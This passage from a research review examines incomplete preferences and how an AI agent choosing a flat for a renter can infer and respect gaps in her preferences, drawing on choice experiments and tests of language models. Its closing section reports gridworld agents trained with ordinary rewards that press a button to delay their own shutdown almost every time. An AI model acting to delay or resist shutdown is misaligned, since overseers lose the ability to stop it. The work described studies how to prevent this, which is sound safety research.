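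A "don't know" answer can still mean several things. In an additional test with 200 people, Nielsen and Rigotti hid some of the payoffs. When both gambles paid 14 dollars in one case and different unknown amounts in the other, 36% answered "don't know". About half gave that answer when the payoffs were written as complicated formulas. This is good evidence that people use the answer honestly, but it also shows that they use it when they lack information or can't do the calculation.

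Nielsen and Rigotti repeated the experiment with known probabilities to find out how much of the original result came from uncertainty about the word of the day. This time 37% gave the answer at least once, hardly fewer than before. They conclude that most of the gaps in people's preferences come from their attitudes to risk, which more information would not change. Of the experiments with gambles, this one is closest to the renter's case.

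This result is compatible with Cettolin and Riedl, who found hardly any repeated use of the random device once the chances were known. If people cannot rank about 3% of comparisons, a list of 21 comparisons should produce an average of only 0.6 such cases per person. Most people would then use the device once or not at all, even if they used it every time they could not rank the options.

Halevy and colleagues object that the payment scheme does not guarantee that answering honestly is in people's interest, and that people who want a random mixture cannot teach the algorithm to give them one. Nielsen and Rigotti admit that their scheme has no such guarantee in theory, and rely on checks such as asking people to compare a gamble with itself. Gerasimou instead ran an experiment without risk that let people choose several options at once. Choosing two options could indicate indifference, and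 choosing none could indicate indecision. One of three models with stable preferences, which could include ties, gaps or both, explained the choices of nearly 60% of the subjects well.

### Reversals under forced choice

Participants in Nielsen and Rigotti's main experiment also answered the same questions in a forced version, without the "same" and "don't know" options. When they stated a definite preference in the unforced version, they chose the other gamble in the forced version 14% of the time, and 95% of participants did this at least once. Counting these participants and those who answered "don't know" as having incomplete preferences gives a total of 98%.

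That figure is hard to take at face value, because a person with a 6% chance of making a mistake on each of 50 questions has about a 95% chance of making at least one. People do make mistakes. When one gamble paid more whatever the word of the day was, they reported preferring it only 89% of the time.

The pattern of reversals provides better evidence. The more often people reversed their choices on a question, the more often other people answered "don't know" to it, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 in the two sets. Inattention alone would not produce this pattern. But people with complete preferences who make small errors would also reverse themselves most often when two gambles are nearly equal in value, and they might answer "don't know" to the same questions. Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that they cannot separate the two explanations. They found that 4.0% of forced choices violated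 transitivity, compared with 1.7% of the strict preferences people gave when they could also answer "same" or "don't know". Including violations that involve ties raises the second figure to 3.3%, which removes much of the difference.

Some preference reversals depend on how the experimenter asks the question. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) describes a study by Amos Tversky and colleagues about two programmes for cleaning a polluted beach. One would clean it completely for $750,000 a year, and the other would clean it partially for $250,000 a year. Of 104 people who chose directly between them, 48% chose the complete clean-up. Another 170 people were shown the programmes with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally good. Their answers implied a preference for the complete clean-up in only 12% of cases.

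Cailloux and Destercke count a preference as missing if it changes when nothing relevant has changed, so they regard such results as evidence of incompleteness. This is partly a matter of definition, since one could equally say that people have a preference and that one of the questions distorts it.

In either case, an agent should be careful when it infers the renter's range from rent discounts, since "how much cheaper would A have to be?" is a fill-in question. If such questions lead her to give money more weight than she does when choosing between real flats, she will name discounts that are too small. Someone whose choices only change at 80 euros might answer 40, and the agent would then store a range of 0.45 to 0.55 instead of 0.4 to 0.6. It can check by showing her flats with discounts of 30, 60 and 90 euros and seeing what she chooses.

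### Why the estimates differ so much

Two other experiments let people say directly that they were unsure. In the 1980s, Michèle Cohen and colleagues found that about 10% of people were undecided when they could answer "I do not know" and have the experimenter choose. In 2015, Robin Cubitt and colleagues found that 87% of participants marked at least one row of a list as "not sure", although they still had to say where in the list they would switch from one option to the other.

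| Experimenters | What counts as a gap | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Answering "I do not know" | About 10% |
| Costa-Gomes and colleagues | Paying to put off choosing a headset | 35% |
| Nielsen and Rigotti | Withholding at least one of 50 comparisons | 39% |
| Cettolin and Riedl | Using a random device at least twice in 21 choices | 48% |
| Agranov and Ortoleva | Answering a repeated question differently | 70% |
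| Halevy and colleagues | At least one of 12 rounds that neither indifference nor hedging explains | 73% |
| Cubitt and colleagues | Marking at least one row as "not sure" | 87% |
| Nielsen and Rigotti | Withholding a comparison or reversing a preference | 98% |

These figures measure different things. Most count anyone who shows a gap at least once, so they rise with the number of questions. For example, the share in Halevy and colleagues' experiment falls from 73% to 42% if we count only people who show a gap in three or more rounds, and to 19% with five or more.

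It also matters whether avoiding a choice costs money. Deferring the choice of a headset does, while marking a row "not sure" is free. Some people randomise or change their answers for reasons other than lacking a preference, whereas "I don't know" counts only people who notice that they have no preference.

An agent makes many choices for one principal, so the share of comparisons is more useful to it than the share of people. Nielsen and Rigotti's 3% is a reasonable starting point for simple gambles with small sums. The rate is probably higher for homes, because choosing between them involves more criteria and an agent will mostly show its principal flats that are close competitors, but these experiments don't measure how much higher.

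### Effort and responsibility

A person may also decline to choose because thinking is hard work. Response times are some evidence that this is not the whole explanation. Nielsen and Rigotti's subjects took 10.5 seconds on average to answer "don't know" and 8.8 to state a preference. In Halevy and colleagues' experiment, the median time was 39.6 seconds in rounds that complete preferences with hedging could not explain and 34.6 in the others. People evidently did not avoid choosing in order to finish sooner. But they may have thought for a while and given up just before they would have found an answer, which response times cannot rule out.

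The wish to avoid responsibility is harder to exclude. Cettolin and Riedl suggest that people like to be able to justify their choices, and that letting a device decide is attractive when they cannot rank the options. Someone with a slight preference could have the same motive. This probably matters little when the worst outcome is missing a prize of 15 euros, but it could matter a great deal in moral choices. If you ask someone which of two patients should receive a kidney and she answers "undecided", she may be unable to rank them, or she may not want to be the person who turns one of them down. An experimenter could then ask which patient she hopes a hospital committee will choose, since an answer would show that she did have a preference.

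The renter may have a mild version of this motive. If the commute turns out to be awful, it is more comfortable to have an agent to blame.

### What an agent can infer from its principal

If a renter hesitates, the agent should infer almost nothing from it. The response-time difference in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment was under two seconds, averaged over many answers, and was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. In the forced version, the times were nearly identical, at 7.7 and 7.6 seconds. A renter who takes an hour to answer a message was probably busy with something else.

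Suppose she chooses A on Monday and B on Thursday, though neither the flats nor her circumstances have changed. As a rough guide, people in the experiment who had stated a preference reversed it 14% of the time, while someone who picks at random will do so 50% of the time. If the agent had put the chance that she has no preference between the flats at 20%, it should now raise it to about 47%. This doesn't settle the matter, and an indifferent person would reverse herself just as often. The agent can then use the small-improvement test and offer her A+ and B, though one answer could again be a slip. Consistent choices don't prove that she has a preference either, because someone with no preference may take the first flat on the list every time.

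If she doesn't reply, she may just be busy. If she answers "I don't know", the agent should first supply any missing facts, because people often gave that answer when Nielsen and Rigotti hid the payoffs. If she still can't choose, the agent can ask whether she would like more time, whether either flat would be fine, and whether 20 euros off one of them would decide it. If she answers "you choose", the agent may pick, but her answer is weak evidence about her preferences.

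An agent could also copy the most useful feature of Nielsen and Rigotti's design by letting its principal choose without treating the choice as evidence of a preference. Next to each flat, it could offer "rent this one" and "rent this one, but don't learn from it". People who know that they have no preference could then get a flat without teaching the agent a false preference. The agent would still learn false preferences from people who don't notice that they have none.

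## Experiments on single recommendations, defaults and short lists

An agent that has found two flats its principal does not rank can send her one lease to sign, preselect one flat and let her change it, or show her both. Experimenters have studied all three approaches, mostly with products such as pens and jam and mostly without AI. They usually created a conflict between attractive options and rarely checked whether people lacked a preference in the strict sense.

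### Adding a second attractive option

In *Choice under Conflict* (1992), Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir argued that people who would rather buy one product than nothing sometimes buy nothing because the shop has a second good product. The second product should not have this effect. *Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993) describes the experiments in detail.

In one experiment, students imagined a one-day sale of CD players. Of the 121 who saw only a popular Sony for $99, 34% preferred to wait until they knew more. Another 124 could also buy a top-of-the-line Aiwa for $169, and 46% of them waited. The number of players on offer does not explain the difference, because only 24% waited in a third group of 62, who saw the Sony beside an inferior Aiwa for $105. Because the groups were small, the increase from 34% to 46% is imprecise, with a rough 95% confidence interval of about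 zero to 24 percentage points.

A second experiment is closer to the renter's problem. People first looked through 12 student apartments. Some then had to choose between one that cost $290 a month and was 25 minutes from campus and one that cost $350 and was 7 minutes away. Others chose between apartments at $290 and $330, both 25 minutes away. Both groups could ask for another option instead, at the risk of losing one or both apartments. Across this experiment and a similar one with gambles, people asked for another option 64% of the time when the choice involved a trade-off and 40% of the time when it didn't. The $290 apartment was in both pairs and was clearly the better one in the pair without a trade-off, so people facing the trade-off should have had no more reason to keep searching.

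The third experiment used real prizes. Eighty students had each earned $1.50. Half could exchange it for a metal pen, and 75% of them did. The other half could exchange it for either the metal pen or a pair of plastic pens, and only 47% did.

Incomplete preferences alone do not explain this result. Suppose a student prefers either prize to $1.50 but does not rank the two prizes. Each prize then beats the money at every weight she accepts, so none of the choice rules discussed earlier, including the inertia rule, permits her to keep the money. A delegate that took either prize for her would have done better than she did by keeping it.

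The rate at which people accept a recommendation is a poor measure of how well it serves them. When students saw only the Sony, 66% bought it. When they could choose between two good players, 54% bought one, and half of those buyers took the Aiwa. An agent that recommended only the Sony would have got more acceptances by hiding a product that many people wanted.

The effect may also be much weaker than these experiments suggest. *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral* (2022) reports 40 direct and conceptual replications, with 26,703 participants in total, which cast doubt on whether the earlier findings replicate. This is much better evidence than experiments on a few groups of students, so an agent should not hide flat B just because seeing two flats might keep the renter from choosing. People do put off choices, as about a third did in the headset experiment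 described earlier, but it remains uncertain whether conflict between the options is the reason.

People sometimes wait for news that would not change their choice. Tversky and Shafir asked 66 students to imagine that they had taken a hard exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii before learning the result. Only 32% bought it, and 61% would pay $5 to keep the offer open until the result arrived. Yet 54% of students who imagined passing and 57% of students who imagined failing bought the holiday. Shafir and colleagues suggest that a student who doesn't know the result has no definite reason to go, because the holiday would be a reward after a pass and a consolation after a failure. If a principal asks for another week to choose between two flats, her agent could ask what she expects to learn and whether it would change her mind. If it wouldn't, she may be better off signing before both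 flats are gone.

### Longer lists

Choice overload is the idea that a larger selection can make people less likely to choose or less satisfied with what they choose. In the best-known experiment, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a jam-tasting table in an upscale grocery shop. Among the 249 shoppers who stopped, 30% of those who saw six jams later bought one, compared with 3% of those who saw 24. A later attempt to replicate the result with 504 shoppers in a German supermarket found practically no difference.

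*Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 comparisons from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect of a larger selection was 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12), where positive numbers mean harm. But the effects varied more than chance would explain. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the estimated spread, about 95% of them lie between −0.66 and 0.70. So a longer list may help or harm quite a lot, depending on the setting.

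Part of the difference comes from how clear people's preferences are. In one experiment by Alexander Chernev, participants chose from 4 or 16 chocolates. The larger selection had an effect of −0.36 on the 45 people who had an ideal chocolate in mind and 0.72 on the 43 who did not. Averaging the two groups gives about 0.17, which describes neither group. Across all the experiments, Scheibehenne and colleagues likewise found that people with expertise or strong prior preferences benefited from more options.

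Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, analysed 99 observations from 7,202 people. They found that overload is more likely when

- the set of options is complex,
- the decision task is difficult,
- people are uncertain about their preferences, or
- people mainly want to save effort.

Once Chernev and colleagues took these conditions into account, the overall effect was significant. This is compatible with an average near zero if the conditions held in only some of the experiments. They also concluded that satisfaction, regret, deferral and switching are interchangeable measures of overload, but a reanalysis by McShane and Böckenholt (2017), *Multilevel Multivariate Meta-analysis with Application to Choice Overload*, shows that the effect varies substantially with the measure. This matters for an agent because a list that makes its principal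 slower to choose may still leave her happier with her flat.

It is unclear whether the renter counts as uncertain about her preferences, because she may know quite precisely that she accepts every weight from 0.4 to 0.6. A delegate's filtering also makes her choice easier by shortening the list but harder by removing the easy comparisons, because each remaining flat is better than the others in some way. A good short list always has many undominated options and no obvious best one, and Scheibehenne and colleagues note that overload probably requires both conditions.

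The small selections in these experiments had seven options on average and the large ones 34, so the average result is also weak evidence about showing two flats or three. Five of the 63 comparisons tested three options against 10 to 30. The larger selection did better in four of the five, though most of the samples were small. These results give no reason to think that a third flat would overwhelm anyone, but the experiments didn't test that directly.

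More recently, Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri (2025), in *Let Me Think About It*, gave over 2,248 people £2.50 per round, divided into a hundred tokens, which they could donate to real charities. People donated £1.59 on average. Showing them more charities raised donations only slightly, by about 4 pence according to the abstract and about five tokens, or 12.5 pence, according to the introduction. It also made people more satisfied, although they found the decision harder and tended to feel more regret. Allowing people to split their money among charities raised donations by more. The renter, however, can choose only one flat, and people avoided the decision more often when they saw many charities but could not support several.

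Yeganloo and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by Hilmy and colleagues on an Indonesian donation platform, where people saw photographs and stories of individual recipients. Donations were highest with three recipients, lower with eight and lower still with ten. Flats are more like these recipients than like names on a list of charities, because each comes with pictures, a floor plan and a commute to imagine. This is a modest reason to keep a list of flats to about three, or to show short summaries first and details on request.

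### Preselecting one option

If the agent sends a lease for flat A already filled in, with a link to switch to B, the renter can still choose B, but she will probably choose A more often. In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found that a default shifted decisions by 0.68 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, they describe this as people choosing the preselected option 27 percent more on average. If people would otherwise split evenly between two options, a standard conversion gives an increase from 50% to about 77%.

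An effect of this size could seriously mislead an agent that learns from her choices. In the earlier model of forced choices, where her weight varies slightly from one choice to the next, she would choose A over B 77% of the time if A were about 30 euros a month cheaper. An agent that preselected A and ignored the effect would therefore conclude that she values A as if it were about 30 euros a month cheaper.

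Results differ widely between the studies behind this average. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) points out that 98% of the variation in the meta-analysis reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, and that many studies found no effect or a negative one. The average may also be too high if studies in which defaults worked were more likely to be published. In research on choice overload, for instance, effects in journal articles were 0.27 standard deviations more positive than those in unpublished work.

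Time pressure explains some of the variation. *The Limits of Defaults* reports four experiments, one of them preregistered with a nationally representative sample, and a meta-analysis that adds four pilots. Defaults that endorsed a desired action, such as donating, had a larger advantage when people had little time to decide, and a trivial advantage or none when they had longer. If these results extend to choosing a flat, preselecting A would influence the renter most when the agent messages her shortly before the offers expire. Sending her both options the day before would then do more for her freedom of choice than including a prominent link to switch.

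A default can leave some parts of a decision unchanged. In the experiment by Yeganloo and colleagues, a default charity had no apparent effect on how much people gave. But which flat the renter ends up in is comparable to which charity received the money, and that can't be inferred from the amount given.

Defaults may also spare people some discomfort. Yeganloo and colleagues cite research by Moche and Västfjäll in which active choices about giving produced more negative feelings than passive defaults did. A principal who finds choosing between homes unpleasant could reasonably ask her agent to preselect one. The agent should then record that she accepted a default, and treat this as weaker evidence of her preferences than an active choice.

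### How the display can change the choice

Even without a preselected option, the other options on the list and the wording of the question can affect what people choose. Shafir and colleagues report several such results.

| What the experimenters changed | Number of people | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Added a clearly worse pen to a choice between an elegant pen and $6 | 106 without it, 115 with it | The share choosing the elegant pen rose from 36% to 46% |
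| Added a $200 microwave with a smaller discount to a choice between a $110 and a $180 one | 60 in each group | The share choosing the $180 microwave rose from 43% to 60% |
| Added a $470 camera to a choice between a $170 and a $240 one | 106 without it, 115 with it | The share choosing the $240 camera rose from about 50% to 57% |
| Asked which of two holiday reservations to cancel instead of which holiday they preferred | 172 in total | The share choosing or keeping the holiday with more striking good and bad features fell from 67% to 52% |

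The first two rows show the decoy effect, in which an option that is clearly worse than one alternative, but not clearly worse than the other, makes the first alternative look better. If the agent shows the renter flats A, A+ and B, A could be a decoy for A+. Nobody should take A, but its presence gives her an easy reason to take A+. So the agent should leave dominated flats off the list even if she would never choose them. The pen result was not significant at the usual 5% level, so it is weaker evidence than it looks from the percentages.

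The cameras illustrate the compromise effect. Adding the most expensive camera made the $240 camera the middle option. Only about one in five people chose the most expensive camera, but the cheapest lost more than half its share and the middle one gained a little. Flat C, with 5.8 for both location and space, is also a middle option. The renter may choose it from a list of A, B and C because a compromise is easy to defend, even though it is not the best flat at any weight she accepts.

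If she does take C, the agent can't immediately tell whether she chose it because of the list or because she likes balance for its own sake, which the weighted total leaves out. It can ask her to compare C with A alone and with B alone. If she takes C both times, her choice probably reflects her values. If she takes C only when all three flats are on the list, the list is the more likely explanation. Shafir and colleagues add that the decoy effect is stronger when people expect to justify their choice to others, as a renter with a partner might.

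The last row of the table concerns how the question is worded. In a similar problem with 170 participants, people decided custody of a child between an unremarkable parent and one with striking strengths and weaknesses. When asked whom to award custody, 64% chose the second parent, and when asked whom to deny it, 55% chose the same parent. Shafir explains this by suggesting that people look for strengths when they choose and for weaknesses when they reject. By that logic, "Which flat shall I rent?" would favour a flat with a wonderful view and a terrible kitchen, and "Which reservation shall I cancel?" would count against it.

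A close replication by Chandrashekar and colleagues failed to reproduce the results for some of these problems. Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, reply that the appeal of several of the original features had changed over three decades, so the same wording no longer tested the same idea. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it is of little use to an agent, which would have to know how its principal feels about each feature before it could predict which way the wording will shift her choice.

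### Whether choosing creates a preference

A choice in these experiments may not reveal a preference that was already there. An experiment by the psychologist Paul Slovic suggests that people often settle difficult choices by a simple rule. Participants saw two gift packages, each containing cash and coupons. One amount was missing, and they filled in the figure that would make the packages equally attractive. A week later they had to choose between the two. If the packages were equally attractive, people should have split about evenly, but 88% took the one that was better on whichever component they considered more important.

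Slovic's explanation is that people follow this rule because it gives them a reason that is easy to state. Alternatively, the packages may never have been equal, because filling in a number leads people to underweight what matters most to them, as may have happened with the beach clean-up described earlier. If Slovic's explanation is right, a renter who has no preference between flats A and B but says that location matters more will take A nearly every time, because she uses the rule to break the tie. An agent could use the same rule on her behalf, with her permission, but should not treat her consistency as evidence that she would still choose A if B were 20 euros cheaper.

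A choice can also change what people want afterwards. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review decades of research in which people valued an option more after choosing it and valued the rejected option less. According to their review, this happens most often when the initial preference is weak or uncertain. People also state different preferences depending on whether they choose, rate or price the options, and survey answers depend on the wording and order of questions. Kanwal and Tran conclude that AI systems shape preferences while finding out about them. *Constructive Alignment* is a position paper and reports no new trial.

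Experiments that compare ratings before and after a choice have to rule out the possibility that the ratings changed but the person's preferences did not. If the first ratings were rough, the choice may reveal which option she slightly preferred all along, and her later ratings will move toward that option. This explanation does not apply to a renter who truly had no preference, so if she values A more after choosing it, her values have changed.

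Such a change is not necessarily bad. Chang would welcome it if the renter had committed to living near the centre, and most people would like to be fond of their home. It is more troubling if the agent's layout decided which flat she chose, and her later satisfaction then seems to confirm that the agent predicted her preference correctly. She might have been just as satisfied with B, so her satisfaction with A does not show that the agent was right to recommend A over B.

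It is also unclear whether people come to like an option that an agent picked without them. In the research that Kanwal and Tran review, people made the choice themselves. A renter may grow fond of any flat she lives in, or she may blame the agent if the neighbours are noisy.

### When the list contains a correct answer

AI researchers study short lists, which they call prediction sets. If a photograph could show either a wolf or a husky, an image classifier can present both labels. Designers can build these lists to include the true label in, say, 95% of cases. Experimenters can then test the lists by comparing how often people name the right animal with a list, with a single suggestion and with no help.

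This measure does not apply to flats A and B, because neither is the right answer. A prediction set helps when it removes wrong labels and leaves a decision that a person can make better than the machine. If the renter has no preference, nothing she knows about the two remaining flats will show her which is correct. The list can still let her form a preference or make the decision herself, but accuracy does not measure either benefit.

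Part of her decision does have a correct answer. She prefers A+ to A, so an experimenter can count how often people given a list take a dominated option. People rarely do this when the difference is obvious. Only 2% took the worse pen, and 3% took the inferior Aiwa. They might do so more often with flats, where a service charge in the small print can make one clearly worse than another. Experiments with prediction sets are a better guide to this part of the agent's task, removing options the principal should not have to consider.

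### What carries over to unranked options

The findings on defaults are the most likely to apply to the renter, because they come from many studies in many settings and a person with no preference between two flats has no reason to undo a preselection. How strongly a default would influence her is much less certain. An agent meant to learn from her answer should therefore preselect neither flat and vary which one it lists first.

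The decoy and compromise effects are a weaker basis for predictions about the renter, because the experiments above used small groups and everyday products. Guarding against them is easy, though. Leaving out a dominated flat does her no harm, and an extra comparison can show whether she likes the compromise flat regardless of what else is on the list. The evidence on deferral and overload is too uncertain to justify hiding options. At most, it supports keeping a detailed list short and telling her what will happen if she doesn't reply.

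None of these experiments with shops and charities involved an agent that had managed someone's affairs for months, so they don't show whether people would trust such an agent's single recommendation more or less than a shop's preselected option. They might trust it more because the agent knows them, or less because they suspect that a landlord is paying for the recommendation.

Researchers studying incommensurable options would first have to find renters who don't rank two flats, for example with the small-improvement test. An agent could then give some of these renters one flat, others a preselected flat that they can change, and others a list of two or three. A month later, the researchers could offer everyone the other flat for 20 euros less and pay for the move. If more people refused after choosing from a list than after receiving a single pick, choosing for themselves would have affected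 their preferences in a way that the agent's pick did not.

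## How AI systems behave when options are incommensurable, in tests and in use

In the experiments with pens, jam and preselected options, somebody had already laid out the choice. An AI agent must first detect that its principal's values leave the choice open, or she will never see a list of options. Some of the most direct evidence on whether language models detect this comes from asking them to choose between two patients.

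### Two patients and one kidney

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave nine language models a series of choices between two patients who needed the same kidney. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, three versions of Gemini, two of DeepSeek, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. All date from 2024 or 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

In the first experiment, Dickerson and colleagues used 14 pairs of patients that other researchers had already shown to people. Each patient was described by age, alcoholic drinks per day and number of dependents. In nine pairs the patients differed in only one respect, and the other five involved a trade-off. Each model answered all 14 questions 60 times, in the same order people had answered them and with its earlier answers still in the conversation.

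Like most people, the models mostly gave priority to younger patients and lighter drinkers. Their choices matched people's less closely on dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku favored patients with fewer dependents. The models' choices also varied much less than people's. People chose the less popular patient 17.3% of the time, while the reported figures for individual models ranged from 0.2% for Llama to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

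This difference matters less for one principal than for a population. If half of a group always prefers one patient and half always prefers the other, the group is split even though nobody in it is undecided. Dickerson and colleagues deliberately compare each model with a population because many people may rely on the same system. If a renter's agent gives the same answer 60 times, the renter learns only that the agent's weights are stable.

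In another experiment, Dickerson and colleagues repeated the choices with a third option, flipping a coin. People used the coin at fairly similar rates across the pairs, while the models hardly used it. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more often than the other models, but still much less often than people did.

The models may have avoided the coin flip only because it left the choice of who gets a kidney to chance. To check, Dickerson and colleagues replaced it with four other answers: both patients deserve the kidney, neither does, they are too similar, or "I need more information". The wording somewhat affected the answers of Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the models rarely chose any of the four.

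None of the four describes incommensurability very well. Patients who are "too similar" are close to equal, and someone who needs more information may have a preference once she gets it. A person who cannot rank a young heavy drinker against an older patient with two children might find that neither answer fits. So the rewordings show that the models' decisiveness doesn't depend on the word "coin", but they don't show how the models would respond to an option such as "these patients differ too much for me to rank them".

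Some people who flipped the coin may have had a preference but wanted to give both patients a fair chance or avoid responsibility, so the share of coin flips probably overstates how often people had no preference. Even so, the models almost never left the choice open when they could, which is a bad sign for a renter who relies on her agent to tell her when a choice is open.

### Which weights the models used instead

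In a further experiment, Dickerson and colleagues examined how the models traded one attribute against another. They combined two ages (30 and 70), two drinking habits (one drink a month and five a day) and two states of health (no other major problem and skin cancer in remission), which gave eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs. They compared the choices of 289 people with 30 runs of each model.

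Every model's top two and bottom two kinds of patient were the same as people's. For the kinds in between, people generally gave more weight to age than to drinking, while many models gave more weight to drinking. Some models chose by a single attribute. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. People were more flexible and sometimes chose an older patient over a young one who drank heavily and had had cancer.

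Economists call this kind of ranking lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order, where the second attribute counts only if the first is tied. A flat-hunting agent that ranked location first would take a flat scoring 8.1 for location and 1 for space over one scoring 8 for location and 9 for space. It would never have trouble ranking two flats with different scores, because no amount of space could make up for even the slightest difference in location.

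Dickerson and colleagues also used pairs of patients on which people were known to disagree, and collected answers from 150 people and 30 answers per question from each model. When one patient was better in every respect, more than 90% of people typically chose that patient, and so did the models. When the attributes conflicted, most models often chose the patient that most people had rejected. These models gave more weight to the years of life a transplant would add and the hours the patient would work afterwards, while people gave more weight to time on the waiting list and obesity.

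So the models could reject a clearly worse option, at least when the description listed every relevant attribute. These are the choices a delegate can get right or wrong. On the remaining pairs, the models applied stable weights of their own. A renter who delegates to such a model would probably avoid A when A+ is available, but she might also get a confident recommendation of A over B based on weights she never gave it.

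### What fine-tuning changed

Dickerson and colleagues then tried to teach four smaller models to choose as people do. They used decisions from 132 people, each of whom had judged 40 pairs of patients. They trained the models on each person's first 30 decisions, 3,960 in total, and tested them on the last 10. The training method, low-rank adaptation, adjusts a small number of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

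| Model | Correct predictions without a coin option, before and after | Correct predictions with a coin option, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54% → 69% | 41% → 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% → 74% | 46% → 59% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58% → 77% | 45% → 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56% → 72% | 41% → 56% |

The gains are large for so little data, but they depend little on what the models had already learned about morality. A decision tree, a much simpler program trained only on this dataset, predicted 78% of the decisions without a coin option and 64% of those with one.

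Before training, none of the four models ever chose to flip the coin. Afterwards they flipped it fairly often, but in more than 60% of the cases where a model did so, the person had made a choice. The models also made a choice in more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped the coin.

Part of this was unavoidable because the training examples described the patients but not the person choosing. If one person flips a coin for a certain pair and another picks the younger patient, a model given only the pair cannot predict both answers. An agent with information about its principal could do better, but when Dickerson and colleagues showed models a few of one person's decisions, the models still failed to recover that person's preferences. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model choose the coin more often without teaching it when a particular principal has no preference. An agent that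 asks its principal about the wrong choices is annoying and unhelpful.

### When written principles conflict

Developers often give models a list of principles rather than examples of choices. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, studied how often such principles leave the answer open. They took two public datasets in which people had compared pairs of chatbot responses, and 21 principles such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". For each principle, GPT-4o judged which response followed it better, or whether neither did. There are then three possibilities:

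- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other.
- **Conflict:** two principles favour different responses.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either response.

The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. Buyl and colleagues compared how people and models decided which principle should win in those cases. They ranked the principles by how often each one won, then counted the pairs of principles that a model ranked in the opposite order from people. Two unrelated rankings would differ on about half of the pairs of principles.

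Reward models learn to predict which response people prefer. On one of the datasets, fine-tuned reward models differed from people on 14% and 21% of pairs. But developers use reward models mainly to train language models, and the priorities did not carry over well. After this training, Llama 3 8B differed from people on 71% of pairs and Mistral 7B on 44%. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Buyl and colleagues tested without further training, differed on 35% and 37%. A developer who has measured how people resolve conflicts therefore cannot assume that the finished model resolves them the same way.

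Wang objects that principles can conflict over two options without making them incommensurable. Like Pareto optimisation, this test picks out some pairs that are easy to rank, such as B and the flat scoring (9, 5). The 15–20% is therefore closer to an upper limit on incommensurability under these 21 principles than to an estimate of it. Even that limit depends on GPT-4o, which judged in every case which response followed a principle better.

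When the principles agreed on which response was better, the people who had compared the responses also went against them, in 29% of such pairs in one dataset and 14% in the other. Buyl and colleagues call these departures arbitrary. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) suggests that they are better seen as people misreading or ignoring the text of a principle. But these people had never received the list of principles, so they may have cared about something it leaves out. Similarly, a renter might reject the bigger, more central of two flats because its photographs show damp.

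### A small-improvement test for language models

Wang concludes that no study has shown a language model identifying two options as incommensurable. Economists who test language models for rationality assume that a model either prefers one option or is indifferent. Researchers who give models moral dilemmas mostly look at which option the models favor. The kidney experiments come closer because they let the model choose a coin flip, but a model could choose it either because it regards the two patients as equal or because it cannot compare them. To distinguish these cases, an experimenter would have to find a pair of patients for which the model chooses the coin flip, make one patient slightly healthier, and check whether it still chooses the flip.

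A more useful test for a delegate would examine how it handles gaps in the principal's preferences, not its own. An experimenter could describe two renters to the same model, one who accepts any weight on location from 0.4 to 0.6 and one whose weight is exactly 0.5. For both renters, the model should decline to rank A above B and should prefer the (9, 5) flat to B. The correct answers differ only for A+ and B, where the model should choose A+ for the second renter and leave the choice open for the first. A harder version would replace the stated weights with a record of past choices and messages, which is what a real agent has.

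It would not be enough for the model to call the choice hard, because, as Wang points out, a language model can discuss the objectives in a choice and describe it as hard by predicting what a person in that position would write. Wang therefore doubts that such a model is making the choice at all. The renter does not need to settle that question, because an agent that signs leases affects her either way. But she needs to know whether its statements that a choice is hard reflect the structure of her preferences or only how people usually write about moving house.

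### Training an agent to lack a preference

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) built agents to lack certain preferences, so that the agents would not care when someone shut them down and would have no reason to resist. Such an agent should prefer better outcomes to worse ones when both take equally long, but have no preference between outcomes that take different lengths of time. Thornley and colleagues define an agent as lacking a preference between two options if it would choose between them at random.

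They trained simple agents to collect coins in small grid mazes. In one maze, the agent has four moves, or eight if it presses a button that delays shutdown. With eight moves it can reach a coin worth 3, and with four it can do no better than a coin worth 2. The agent plays the maze many times in a row, and its reward for a coin is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here i is the number of the round, a is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length of game, and k is the number of lengths available. The value of the coin is c, and m is the most the agent could have collected in a game of that length. Thornley and colleagues set λ to 0.9. In the second round, an agent that repeats its first choice gets about 0.95 times the basic reward c/m, and one that switches gets about 1.05 times. An agent that presses the button every time would be getting less than 4% of the basic reward by the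 64th round.

Because the agent has no information about which round it is in or what it did before, it can't alternate between lengths. Its best policy is to choose the length at random and then collect the best coins it can. The trained agents did roughly this, pressing the button about half the time. Agents that received an ordinary reward for coins pressed it almost every time.

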